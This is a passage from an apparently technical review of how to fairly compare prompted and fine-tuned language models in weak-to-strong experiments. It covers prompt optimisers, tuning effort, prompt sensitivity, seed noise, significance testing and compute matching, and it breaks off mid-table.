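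Using the same prompt for both models doesn't make the comparison fair, because fine-tuning can change which prompts work. Another fine-tuned model, VeriThoughts-7B, solved 95.6% of the problems on the VeriThoughts benchmark with the plain prompt, compared with 80.1% for the general Qwen2.5 model of the same size. When the prompt asked for a structured answer with reasoning, the fine-tuned model fell to 67.9% and the general one rose to 84.8%. So the fine-tuned model was either 15.5 points ahead or 16.9 behind, depending on the prompt. Its largest loss with any of the more elaborate prompts was 39 points.

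Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, found a similar effect without fine-tuning. They ranked five models from 2024 on eight tasks, first with a shared prompt and then with instructions optimised separately for each model. The average rank correlation between the two rankings was only 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. They ran each optimisation only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

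### Prompt optimisers against weight training

Automatic prompt optimisers make it easier to put serious effort into prompting. An optimiser is a program that has a language model propose changes to a prompt, tests them on examples and keeps the ones that score well. DSPy, a popular software framework, includes several, such as MIPROv2, which searches over combinations of instructions and solved examples.

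*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares a prompt optimiser, also called GEPA, with a form of weight training on the same model, Qwen3 8B. The optimiser tries a prompt on three training examples, then gives a language model the attempts, scores and written feedback so that it can propose a revised prompt. If the revision does better on the same three examples, GEPA tests it on the full validation set. To avoid getting stuck on one approach, GEPA keeps revising any prompt that is the best so far on at least one validation example, even if other prompts have a higher average. It finally returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

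The weight training used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that has the model answer each question several times and makes the answers that score above their average more likely. Both methods had the same labelled examples. These ranged from 45 for training and 45 for validation on competition mathematics to 150 for training and 300 for validation on three of the other tasks. The table gives averages over six tasks.

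| Method | Average score | Scored attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 45.2 | none |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 2,270 to 6,926 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | 24,000 |
| GEPA | 54.9 | 1,839 to 7,051 |

Training the weights with GRPO scored 3.7 points higher than the starting prompt and 1.1 points higher than MIPROv2, but 5.9 points lower than GEPA. If the comparison had included only MIPROv2, the older optimiser, training would have looked slightly better than prompting. The order also varied by task. On competition mathematics, GRPO beat GEPA by 38% to 32%.

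The attempt counts in the table aren't quite comparable. GEPA's count includes validation, which took up most of its attempts, while GRPO's 24,000 are all for training, so GRPO's real total was higher. But each attempt gave GEPA more information. On a task that required finding several documents, for example, GEPA's feedback listed the ones still missing, whereas GRPO received only a score. It is also hard to judge how well GRPO was tuned, because Agrawal and colleagues say only that they explored "several values" of three settings by hand. Their results table doesn't include a model with both an optimised prompt and weight training, the combination that did best in the chemistry study.

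This is good evidence that an optimised prompt can be a much stronger baseline than a first draft. It is much weaker evidence about fine-tuning on weak labels, because GRPO learns from scores based on correct answers rather than from a supervisor's labels.

GEPA doesn't always improve results. Collini and colleagues ran it on two of their models with 100 Verilog problems for optimisation and 25 for validation. The resulting prompts did about as well as their existing structured prompt with reasoning. Giving GEPA more examples and iterations produced more detailed prompts but no better scores. They think the models lacked knowledge of circuit design that no prompt could supply, though their existing prompt may also have been close to the best available.

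The prompt optimiser's budget also matters. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) reports that with a limit of 250 calls, GEPA returned its five-word starting prompt unchanged in 15 of 21 runs. With 1,000 calls, this happened in 5% of runs, and the average score was 4.8 points higher. Researchers could therefore truthfully report that they used a leading optimiser even though their baseline was still the starting prompt.

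### Most optimisers need gold labels

Optimising a prompt usually requires identifying wrong answers, normally with gold labels. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the optimised prompt then has the same fault as a prompt chosen with gold labels. The optimiser in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) used 100, 200 or 300 labelled examples, half to find mistakes and half to choose among revised prompts. Sadjoli and colleagues allowed up to 200 for training and 300 for validation when they optimised a prompt's solved examples along with its instructions. *CALICO* (2026), a system for annotating text, runs MIPROv2, GEPA and a third optimiser on labels from experts. It also checks that the final prompt contains no validation or test example word for word, but this check can't detect labels that influenced the instructions without appearing in them.

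*PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) describes a prompt optimiser that can work without labels. It needs only a starting prompt and criteria in ordinary language, and it improves the prompt using preferences instead of correct answers. On six of nine reasoning tasks, it did nearly as well without labels as with them. But optimisers can learn to game the criteria, which Singhal and colleagues found in 37% of cases with their method and 86% with TextGrad, an older optimiser. An optimiser could also use weak labels, but it might then write the supervisor's mistakes into the prompt.

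### Three ways to count effort

"We tuned both methods" says very little unless the researchers also say how much. Three quantities are reasonably easy to record, apart from the cost in computation:

- **Configurations tried.** Each different prompt counts as one, and so does each different combination of training settings. Failed attempts count too.
- **Scored examples consumed.** Every comparison of an answer with a label counts, even if the same label has been used before. The number of different labels is worth reporting separately. On one question-answering task, for example, GEPA had 450 labels but used 6,871 scored attempts.
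- **Person-hours.** This includes writing prompts, reading wrong answers, adjusting training and writing any feedback that an optimiser receives.

Effort can look quite different depending on whether it is measured in configurations tried, validation answers scored or human work. When Sadjoli and colleagues optimised only the instructions, the optimiser took 24 steps and checked each proposed revision on up to 100 validation examples. It therefore tried at most 24 new configurations and scored at most 2,400 validation answers, perhaps with very little human work. A researcher who reads 50 wrong answers closely and rewrites the prompt once has tried one new configuration and may have improved the prompt just as much.

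*When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026) compares ways of combining calls to language models. To keep the effort equal, it gives every method the same budget for GEPA, with 100 training examples per benchmark and the same limits on scoring calls and the amount of text processed. On one mathematics benchmark, GEPA could not improve on the starting prompt, so the researchers used a slightly better one that they had written by hand, which made the human work unequal even though the call budget was still equal.

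### How the best score grows with the number of trials

A single best score doesn't show how much searching it took to find. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed instead reporting a curve of the best validation score a researcher should expect after one trial, two trials and so on. The curve needs no extra experiments because it uses the scores from trials already run.

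Suppose the researcher picked the settings for each trial at random. Write V for the score of one trial. The chance that all of n trials score at most v is P(V ≤ v)ⁿ, and the chance that they all score below v is P(V < v)ⁿ. The difference is the chance that the best of them scores exactly v, so

$$E[\text{best of } n] = \sum_v v\,\big(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big).$$

The probabilities come from the observed scores. If five trials scored 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, the expected best is 70 for one trial, 74 for two and 76 for three. In *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved that this estimate is biased and tends to be too low. This happens because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. In the example, averaging the better score over all ten pairs of different trials gives 75 instead of 74.

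These curves show how unequal effort changes the value of supervision. In an invented example, prompts average 75% accuracy with a standard deviation of 2 points, and fine-tuning runs average 70% with a standard deviation of 5. The table shows the expected value of supervision in points, assuming that both accuracies are normally distributed and that the experimenter always identifies the best trial.

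| | 1 training run | 4 training runs | 16 training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 prompt | −5.0 | +0.1 | +3.8 |
| 4 prompts | −7.1 | −1.9 | +1.8 |
| 16 prompts | −8.5 | −3.4 | +0.3 |

Fine-tuning's lead over prompting ranges from −8.5 to +3.8, depending on how much effort goes into each method. Even with equal effort, the lead rises from −5.0 with one trial each to +0.3 with 16. Fine-tuning gains more from extra trials here because its results vary more. In such a case, prompting is better with few trials and the methods are about equal with more.

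Dodge and colleagues found that which method does better can depend on the tuning budget. When sorting film reviews into five grades, a simple classifier did better for up to about ten trials, and a neural network did better after that. With ELMo, an early pretrained language model, keeping the weights fixed worked better on a budget of between about six hours and a day, while fine-tuning worked better with ten days. An earlier paper had concluded that fixed weights were better, but this was true only for the smaller budgets.

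They also used published scores to estimate how much tuning had gone into them. In a paper that introduced a new model for judging whether one sentence follows from another, the simplest baseline's reported accuracy corresponded to about two tuning trials and the new model's to about 20. With a larger tuning budget, all the models improved substantially on their published scores, and the best model depended on the budget.

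The formula assumes independent trials, which fits random searches over training settings but not most work on prompts, where a person or an optimiser normally bases each new prompt on what went wrong with the last one. To get a proper curve for such a search, the experimenter has to repeat the whole search several times and record the best score so far at each stage.

### Equal trials, unequal starting points

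Giving both methods 20 trials may still be unfair, because 20 trials cover some search spaces much better than others. Dodge and colleagues point out that researchers have already narrowed the range of sensible settings for familiar models, so a random trial within that range is more likely to be good. Searching three learning rates that earlier papers found to work is much easier than searching every possible prompt. But an experienced writer's list of 20 prompts may include no bad ones. Counting hours instead of trials doesn't fully solve this, because it leaves out the hours already spent narrowing the range.

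Experience in writing prompts is especially hard to record. Someone who has worked with a model for a year may produce a very good prompt in ten minutes, and the paper will describe it as a single attempt. Nowak, Figge and Häussler (2025), in *AI-Based Measurement of Innovation*, found that further prompt engineering brought only marginal gains once experts had carefully developed and validated a prompt. It would be easy to conclude from this that prompts hardly matter, but most of the effort had gone into the starting point. (Fine-tuning on expert labels still gave the best results.)

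A copied prompt can also carry over the benefit of earlier tuning. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had optimised for Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 mini, where they raised the average score by 9.0 points. Optimising directly for GPT-4.1 mini raised it by 12.2 points. An experimenter who borrowed the Qwen3 8B prompts could report no tuning and still get about three quarters of the gain from direct optimisation.

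If the experimenter can't make the effort equal, it helps to know which side had more. Dodge and colleagues note that when a method wins despite a smaller budget, giving it more wouldn't change the conclusion. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which compares two training methods, gave the simpler one 27 tuning runs and GRPO a single recipe with no search, so that a poorly tuned baseline couldn't explain a win for GRPO. A weak-to-strong experiment could similarly put more work into the prompt than into the training. A win for fine-tuning would then be convincing, but a loss would be ambiguous. Some effort may still go uncounted, as in the GRPO comparison, where the recipe came from another paper and may have been tuned at length there.

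## How far can prompt wording and chance change the result?

Two prompts written with equal effort can get very different scores from the same model, and so can two fine-tuning runs that differ only in random seed. A comparison of one prompt with one fine-tuning run therefore depends partly on luck.

### Formats and orders in older models

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the formatting of few-shot prompts, such as capital letters, spacing, line breaks, the punctuation after words like "Passage", and the numbering of answer options. The examples and their order stayed the same. For each of 53 tasks, they drew 10 formats at random and measured the spread, the best format's accuracy minus the worst's. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, with the 13-billion-parameter Llama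 2. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over a larger set of formats.

A format that suited one model often didn't suit another. Between the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, when one led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format 14% of the time.

The order of the examples could matter just as much. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) put four labelled film reviews in the prompt of a small GPT-3 model and asked it whether other reviews were positive. Reordering the same four reviews moved accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Lu and colleagues saw similar swings over all 24 orders of four examples, and adding more examples didn't reliably reduce them. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. The largest GPT-3's accuracy had a standard deviation of only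 0.6 points on film reviews, but 7.3 points when it had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

### Correcting a bias towards certain answers

Zhao and colleagues traced much of this variation to three biases. The model favours answers that are frequent in the prompt, answers near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its pretraining text. When a prompt had three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the small GPT-3 model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative.

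Their correction, contextual calibration, needs no labels. The experimenter replaces the test question with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each answer. An unbiased model would give every answer the same probability. Write p<sub>v</sub> for the probability of answer v on a real question and c<sub>v</sub> for its probability on the meaningless one. The calibrated answer is the one with the largest ratio

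$$\frac{p_v}{c_v}.$$

With one prompt, the model gave the input "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive and a 38.2% chance of being negative. If it then gives a real review a 60% chance of being positive, dividing by the "N/A" probabilities yields 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the calibrated answer is "negative".

When the largest GPT-3 sorted news by topic with no examples in the prompt, calibration raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. With four examples, calibration raised accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9% and cut the standard deviation across different sets of examples from 10.9 points to 1.3. But on one task the smaller model's standard deviation rose slightly, and Lu and colleagues found that accuracy still varied a lot with the order of the examples after calibration.

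Calibration uses no gold labels, so a weak-to-strong experiment can apply it to the prompting baseline. Without it, the experiment can overstate the benefit of fine-tuning on weak labels. In the news example, a student that reached 74% after fine-tuning on weak labels would appear to have gained 30 points from supervision, but shifting the model's threshold between answers would have produced the same gain.

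### How sensitive are newer models?

Li and colleagues repeated the work on example order with open models of up to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano. They tested ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, and changing the examples gave 2.3. GPT-5 nano was about average. Some of this variation is chance, because two equally good orders would rarely produce exactly the same number of correct answers on the 500 test questions.

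Larger commercial models seem even steadier. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. One prompt only asked for the answer, another described an expert tutor and a method, and a third required a single-letter answer. Across the three prompts, GPT-5 scored between 98.6% and 98.8%, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8% and 98.0%. Scores that close to 100% have little room to vary, but QwQ-32B, an open model, had more room and still stayed between 93.2% and 93.3%.

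*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) tested models on four equivalent wordings of a clinical task and measured how well each model's answers agreed across them, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964 and GPT-5 scored 0.947, while weaker open models often changed their answers.

Small models can still be very sensitive to prompt wording. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested ten chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On film reviews, the spread over four prompts ranged from 2.8 points for one model to 91.6 for another, and larger models weren't reliably steadier.

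So the very large swings of 2021 are probably a poor guide to today's leading chat and reasoning models. They may be a better guide to weak-to-strong experiments, which often use small base models not trained to follow instructions. The stray space that lowered the Llama baselines, described earlier, was a formatting effect of this kind.

### Is the scoring at fault?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompts each. For multiple-choice questions, the usual method compares the probabilities of the answer options. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, had a standard deviation of 28 points across prompts. When another language model compared Gemma's written answers with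 the correct ones, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable.

In a separate experiment that supports this, Karmakar and Chatterjee asked five models to reason before answering, but scored only the first character of each reply. Average accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell from 79.6% with the other prompts to 14.2%. Searching the same replies for the final answer raised it to 75.5%, and making the models finish with a single letter gave 80.8%, so the scoring caused almost all of the drop. Their figures for film reviews also rely on the first character, so some of that 91.6-point spread may come from the scoring too.

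Better scoring doesn't remove all sensitivity to prompt wording. Hua and colleagues had people check answers to 50 questions per benchmark. On 73% of the questions, the answers from the 12 prompts were all right or all wrong. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, this was true of only 52%. The choice of prompt still affected which questions a model got right, even where its overall accuracy barely changed.

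Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, found the same thing in four small models. On average, 54% of the variation on individual questions disappeared when he compared the best and worst prompts for a whole dataset, because different prompts were best for different questions. (He scored answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, which formatting can also affect.)

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rewording the instructions given to a model used as a judge can change its verdicts and sometimes reverse the ranking of the models it judges. Rules can work just as well as a model judge where correct answers are easy to recognise. On competition mathematics, Hua and colleagues got equally stable results from a program that could tell when two expressions were equal.

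For weak-to-strong experiments, it matters little whether the model or the scoring is at fault. These experiments usually have the model choose between "True" and "False" as the next word, which is close to the method that made Gemma 2 look erratic. If a prompted base model would naturally answer in other words, its score comes out too low, which makes supervision look more valuable than it is.

### Random seeds and data order

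Fine-tuning results vary too. Lu and colleagues contrast the large swings of prompting with supervised fine-tuning, where different starting points typically gave a standard deviation below 1 point. But the variation can be larger. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports results for five seeds on standard language benchmarks, and the standard deviations work out at 4.3, 3.6 and 3.5 points on the three tasks it singles out as most variable.

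Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek three times, changing only the seed. The runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They had spent weeks interpreting differences between training recipes, all of them smaller than this 7.7-point range. Three runs are far too few to measure a standard deviation well, but if it really is about 4.4 points, as these suggest, the number of runs n that each method needs to have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference Δ is roughly

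$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\times 4.4}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a difference of 6.3 points would therefore take about 11 runs per method, and detecting 3.2 points would take about 40. The researchers couldn't do that many. In the bad run, 41% of answers were also not in the requested format, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so format can make fine-tuning scores erratic as well.

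A seed usually controls several things at once, and researchers don't always vary what they think they are varying. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), the seed changed the starting weights, but because of how the training code worked, all three runs saw the data in the same order. The paper therefore calls its standard deviations a lower bound, though the true values may not be much higher. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the final loss of a small language model had a standard deviation across runs of 0.0076 when only the starting weights changed, 0.0072 when only the data order changed, and 0.0082 when both did. Either source alone produced most of the variation, but this was pretraining loss, and the pattern may not hold for accuracy after fine-tuning.

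The choice of training examples adds further variation, especially when there are few of them. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the supervisor adds variation too. A supervisor retrained with a new seed will make partly different mistakes, and the student will learn from those instead. An experimenter who trains three students on one supervisor's labels can't measure this variation.

### When noise becomes bias

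A sensible prompt picked at random may score above or below the average for such prompts. These errors cancel out over many independent experiments, but in a single experiment an unlucky prompt can make supervision look too valuable, and a lucky one can make it look less valuable than it is. Using gold labels to pick the best of many prompts always makes supervision look less valuable, while picking the luckiest fine-tuning seed makes it look more valuable.

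Reusing one prompt everywhere also turns noise into bias. If researchers use the same badly formatted prompt as the baseline for every dataset and student, all the results are wrong in the same direction, and averaging them doesn't remove the error.

Nor does a bigger test set. With P prompts, R training runs and N test questions, the standard error of the value of supervision (the typical size of its chance error) is roughly

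$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_N^2}{N}},$$

where the three σs are the standard deviations due to prompts, runs and individual questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared a huge number of pairs of models and found that for two models with accuracy near p, σ<sub>N</sub> is usually close to √(p(1 − p)). At 80% accuracy that is 40 points. The table assumes standard deviations of 4 points across prompts and 2 across runs.

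| Prompts | Training runs | Test questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.0 |

Ten times as many questions hardly help, while nine more prompts and four more runs cut the error by more than half. (The formula treats the three sources as independent, which is a simplification, since the best prompt differs from question to question.)

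### Mean, median, worst or best prompt

An experimenter who has tried several prompts can turn the scores into a baseline in several ways. Suppose five prompts score 52%, 74%, 76%, 77% and 81%, and the student averages 78% over several seeds.

| Baseline | Accuracy | Value of supervision | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 72% | +6 | How much does fine-tuning gain, on average, over a prompt picked at random from the list? |
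| Median | 76% | +2 | Does fine-tuning beat a typical prompt? |
| Worst | 52% | +26 | How much could fine-tuning save someone who picks badly? |
| Best | 81% | −3 | Does fine-tuning beat the best prompt on the list, if gold labels are available to find it? |

The mean is sensitive to one broken prompt. Without the prompt that scored 52%, the mean would be 77% and the value of supervision would be only +1. Dropping that prompt for its low gold accuracy would leak gold labels. An experimenter could instead set a rule in advance to drop any prompt that gets almost the same answer to every question, or use the median, which doesn't need such a rule.

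The gap between the best and worst scores can only grow as the experimenter tries more prompts. Sclar and colleagues note that their spreads, measured over 10 formats per task, are lower bounds for this reason. They recommend reporting the range over plausible formats instead of a single score. This range shows how fragile a baseline is, but it can't replace the baseline. For most weak-to-strong experiments, the more natural baseline is the mean or median score over prompts written without gold labels, compared with the mean or median over training runs.

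### Small gaps make PGR noisy

PGR divides any chance error in the student's accuracy by the gap between supervisor and ceiling. If those two endpoints are fixed, its standard error is

$$\text{SE(PGR)} = \frac{\text{SE}(S)}{C - W}.$$

If a student gets around 80% of 700 test questions right, its accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. This is equivalent to a standard error of 0.05 in PGR when the gap is 30 points, and 0.3 when the gap is 5 points. With the 5-point gap, a measured PGR of 0.5 is compatible with a true PGR anywhere from about −0.1 to 1.1.

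The endpoints have errors of their own. For small errors, the change in PGR is approximately

$$\Delta\text{PGR} \approx \frac{\Delta S - (1-\text{PGR})\,\Delta W - \text{PGR}\,\Delta C}{C - W}.$$

If all three accuracies have independent standard errors of 1.5 points and PGR is 0.5, the standard error of PGR grows to about 0.06 at the larger gap and 0.37 at the 5-point gap. Using the same test questions for all three usually makes PGR's standard error smaller. The approximation is unreliable at the 5-point gap because the gap itself is so uncertain.

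*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (Guo and Yang, 2024) reports a grade-school mathematics test on which one supervisor scored 11.6%, the student 9.2% and the ceiling 12.6%. Because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was only 1 point, the student's 2.4-point loss gave a PGR of −2.43. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 12% has a standard error of about 1 point from chance alone, as large as that gap. On two other tasks, the same pair's supervisor beat the ceiling, which made PGR meaningless.

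One such value can dominate an average over datasets. The median is safer, and so is reporting the value of supervision in percentage points.

### Paired comparisons and resampling

When the prompted and fine-tuned models answer the same test questions, the experimenter should compare them question by question. Many questions are easy or hard for both, so their scores rise and fall together, and a paired comparison removes this shared luck. Let b be the share of questions that only the student gets right, and c the share that only the prompted model gets right. Then the value of supervision is b − c, and its standard error is

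$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{N}}.$$

Suppose that on 1,000 questions the student scores 78% and the prompted model 75%, with b = 7% and c = 4%. The paired standard error is 1.0 point. It would be 1.9 points if the two scores were treated as coming from different sets of questions. By convention, a difference counts as statistically significant if it is at least about two standard errors, because chance would produce one that large only 5% of the time if there were no true difference. The 3-point gain is therefore significant only when the paired standard error is used.

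Wang, who builds on the statistical methods in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), also recommends drawing several answers to each question and averaging the scores. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models with accuracies near 50% must differ by about 11 points to be significantly different in an unpaired test. Pairing reduces the required difference to 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

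A significant paired test does not show that the result would hold with other prompts or seeds. In 76% of the reversals that Sclar and colleagues found between the two Llama 2 models, both of the opposite results were statistically significant. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering benchmark, more pairs differed significantly than chance would produce, so the seed alone had caused real differences between models.

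Small tests can also produce false alarms. One of the small models that Ku tested scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts on a 77-question exam, a difference that looked significant (p = .010). On the 1,037 questions, the scores were 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7%, and the effect disappeared. Ku still couldn't show that the prompts were equivalent to within 2 points for this model, as he could for GPT-5. He only failed to find a difference, which is much weaker evidence that the prompts perform alike.

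An experimenter can use the bootstrap to allow for several sources of chance at once. The basic version draws questions at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample is as large as the original set, and then recalculates the value of supervision. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval for the true value. Sadrieh repeated this 9,999 times within each dataset, comparing the methods on the same questions each time, and averaged over datasets.

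Resampling only the questions covers new questions from the same datasets. To cover other prompts and training runs, each round has to resample those too, while scoring both methods on the same questions. With very few runs the interval will still be too narrow, because resampling three runs, for example, captures on average only two thirds of the true variance between runs. If the claim is about language tasks in general, the experimenter has to resample whole datasets or treat each dataset as a single observation.

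### Sixteen wins out of 21

EleutherAI did the latter in its replication of weak-to-strong training. The student was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and the supervisor was a Qwen model with half a billion. The researchers used the four data splits described in the first section and started with 25 datasets. They dropped four because the supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly on them, leaving no gap to recover. The student beat its supervisor on all of the other 21.

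They then compared plain fine-tuning with the confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own answers. The confidence loss did better on 16 of the 21 datasets, but a paired t-test, which compares the average gain with how much the gains vary between datasets, gave p = .135. If the confidence loss made no difference on average, chance would produce a gain at least this large in 13.5% of such experiments. A Wilcoxon test, which ranks the gains and losses by size and so limits the influence of extreme ones, gave p = .079. Both p-values are for an improvement only, and testing for a change in either direction would double them.

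Counting wins alone gives a different answer. If each dataset were a coin toss, 16 or more wins out of 21 would happen only 1.3% of the time. This suggests that the confidence loss helps more often than it hurts, but the t-test gives little evidence that it helps on average, since a few large drops can cancel many small gains. The same could happen if fine-tuning beat prompting on 16 of 21 datasets, so researchers should decide before they see the results whether they are testing how often a method wins or how much it helps on average.

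EleutherAI concluded that the evidence for the confidence loss was weak. That seems right, particularly because the confidence loss was the most promising of several changes EleutherAI tried, and the best of several will often look good by luck. The datasets also aren't fully independent, since one set of science questions appears twice, with and without supporting text. But p = .135 doesn't show that the confidence loss is useless. Burns and colleagues found that it helped most when the student was far stronger than its supervisor. EleutherAI estimates that those results would predict only a small effect at the model sizes it used, and a test on 21 datasets could easily miss a small effect.

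## How should data and compute be matched?

Averaging over prompts and seeds does not correct for one method always having more data or compute. A student fine-tuned on thousands of weak labels has learned from far more data than a five-example prompt contains, but the prompted model may be larger or may reason at length before it answers. The table shows whether each common difference raises or lowers the measured value of supervision, compared with a design that gives both methods the same data and compute.

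| Difference | Measured value of supervision |
|---|---|
| The prompted model is larger than the student | Too low |
| The student learns from more labelled examples than the prompt holds | Too high |
| Only the student benefits from a pool of unlabelled inputs | Too high |
| Only the student gets a new output layer for the task | Too low with few labels, but too high if the prompted model can give invalid answers |
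| Only the prompted model reasons before answering | Too low |
| Only the prompted model combines answers from several prompts | Too low |
| More computation goes into training than into finding a prompt | Too high |
| The prompted model uses more computation per question | Too low |

### A small fine-tuned model against a large prompted one

In the early 2020s, several studies concluded that prompting generalises better than fine-tuning to questions unlike the training examples. Most of them prompted a large model, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, and fine-tuned a much smaller one, such as a version of RoBERTa with 350 million. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison using the same models for both methods. These were seven OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and each method was given 16 labelled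 examples.

In one task, the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test used pairs of sentences that share most of their words, which catches models that judge by word overlap. After training on a dataset called RTE, the fine-tuned model beat the same model with a prompt by 12 points at 6.7 billion parameters and by 11 points at 13 billion. At 30 billion, prompting was 2 points ahead. But when the 30-billion-parameter model with a prompt was compared with the fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model, prompting led by 11 points, so a mismatch in size was enough to make fine-tuning look much worse.

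Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models can generalise well outside the training distribution, and they found a similar pattern with a second family of models. But their comparison wasn't fully equal. For the figures above, they chose when to stop training by accuracy on a gold-labelled validation set, so fine-tuning used more than 16 gold labels. For their main charts, they chose by accuracy on the out-of-distribution test itself. They also found that 50 gold labels from that test were enough to identify the best stopping point.

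Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, compared models of very different sizes. They fine-tuned T0, an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on many other tasks, by keeping its original weights fixed and training a small set of added numbers that scale its internal activations. With 20 to 70 gold labels per dataset, the fine-tuned T0 scored 72.4% over nine datasets, while the largest GPT-3 scored 66.6% with examples in its prompt.

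T0 scored 66.9% zero-shot, slightly more than GPT-3 did with examples, and fine-tuning raised T0's score by 5.5 points. The fine-tuned model's 5.8-point lead over GPT-3 is close to that gain only because T0's earlier training had made up for its smaller size. Zero-shot was the right baseline for T0, since examples in the prompt made it worse. The fine-tuned T0 also scored 75.8% on RAFT, the benchmark of practical tasks on which non-experts scored 73.5%. This is Liu and colleagues' cleanest result, because they did not tune their method for RAFT and its test labels are hidden.

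Their compute figures need the same care. They estimate that the fine-tuned T0 needed over 1,000 times less computation per question than GPT-3, and that training it took as much computation as having GPT-3 answer about 20 questions. GPT-3 could store and reuse its processing of the examples, which would cut its computation about 41-fold. The remaining gap of roughly 30-fold comes entirely from the difference between the models. If T0 itself had to read 41 examples before every question, fine-tuning would save computation overall only after about 600 questions, not 20. The estimate also leaves out a one-time preparatory stage that trained the added numbers on other tasks, using 200 times as many examples as fine-tuning on one dataset.

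### Thousands of examples in a prompt

OPT's prompts could hold only 2,048 tokens, so 32 examples from RTE were already too many. Today's prompts can hold far more, so keeping them short is often a choice. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*, Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 up to 5,390 labelled bank queries, or 70 for each of 77 types. Accuracy rose steadily and levelled off at 50 to 70 per type. *Revisiting In-Context Learning with Long Context Language Models* (2024) reports that, for some datasets, every available example fits in the prompt without filling it.

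Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, compared such many-shot prompts with fine-tuning. They mainly used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and tested five tasks with between 6 and 151 possible labels. Increasing the number of examples in the prompt from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by 36.8 points on average. With few labelled examples, prompting generally beat LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Full fine-tuning did best on most datasets, but only with far more examples than the prompt could hold. On the task with 151 possible labels, fine-tuning never beat prompting at the same number of examples.

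Even counting the labels in a prompt can understate how much labelled data was used. Bertsch and colleagues also tried searching the whole training set for the examples most similar to each test question. On the bank queries, this raised accuracy by 51.5 points when the prompt held a single example. A fair count would include all of the labelled queries searched, about 10,000, and not only the one in the prompt.

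Outside knowledge is another hidden source of data. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), leading AI models edited a small model's weights using 16 solved examples. They matched fine-tuning on the same 16 only when they could add examples from their own knowledge. Without those additions, GPT-6 Astra's edits lost about 12 points and fell 5 to 7 points behind fine-tuning. A person or AI model writing a prompt can add information in the same way, and the label count won't include it.

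### Five examples against thousands test a package

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) shows the effect of the number of labels most clearly. It compares prompting and fine-tuning with the same gold labels, using Google's Gemma 2 models on 23 difficult reasoning tasks. The table shows average accuracy for the model with 9 billion parameters.

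| Method | 30 labels | About 150 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 57.1% | 56.6% |
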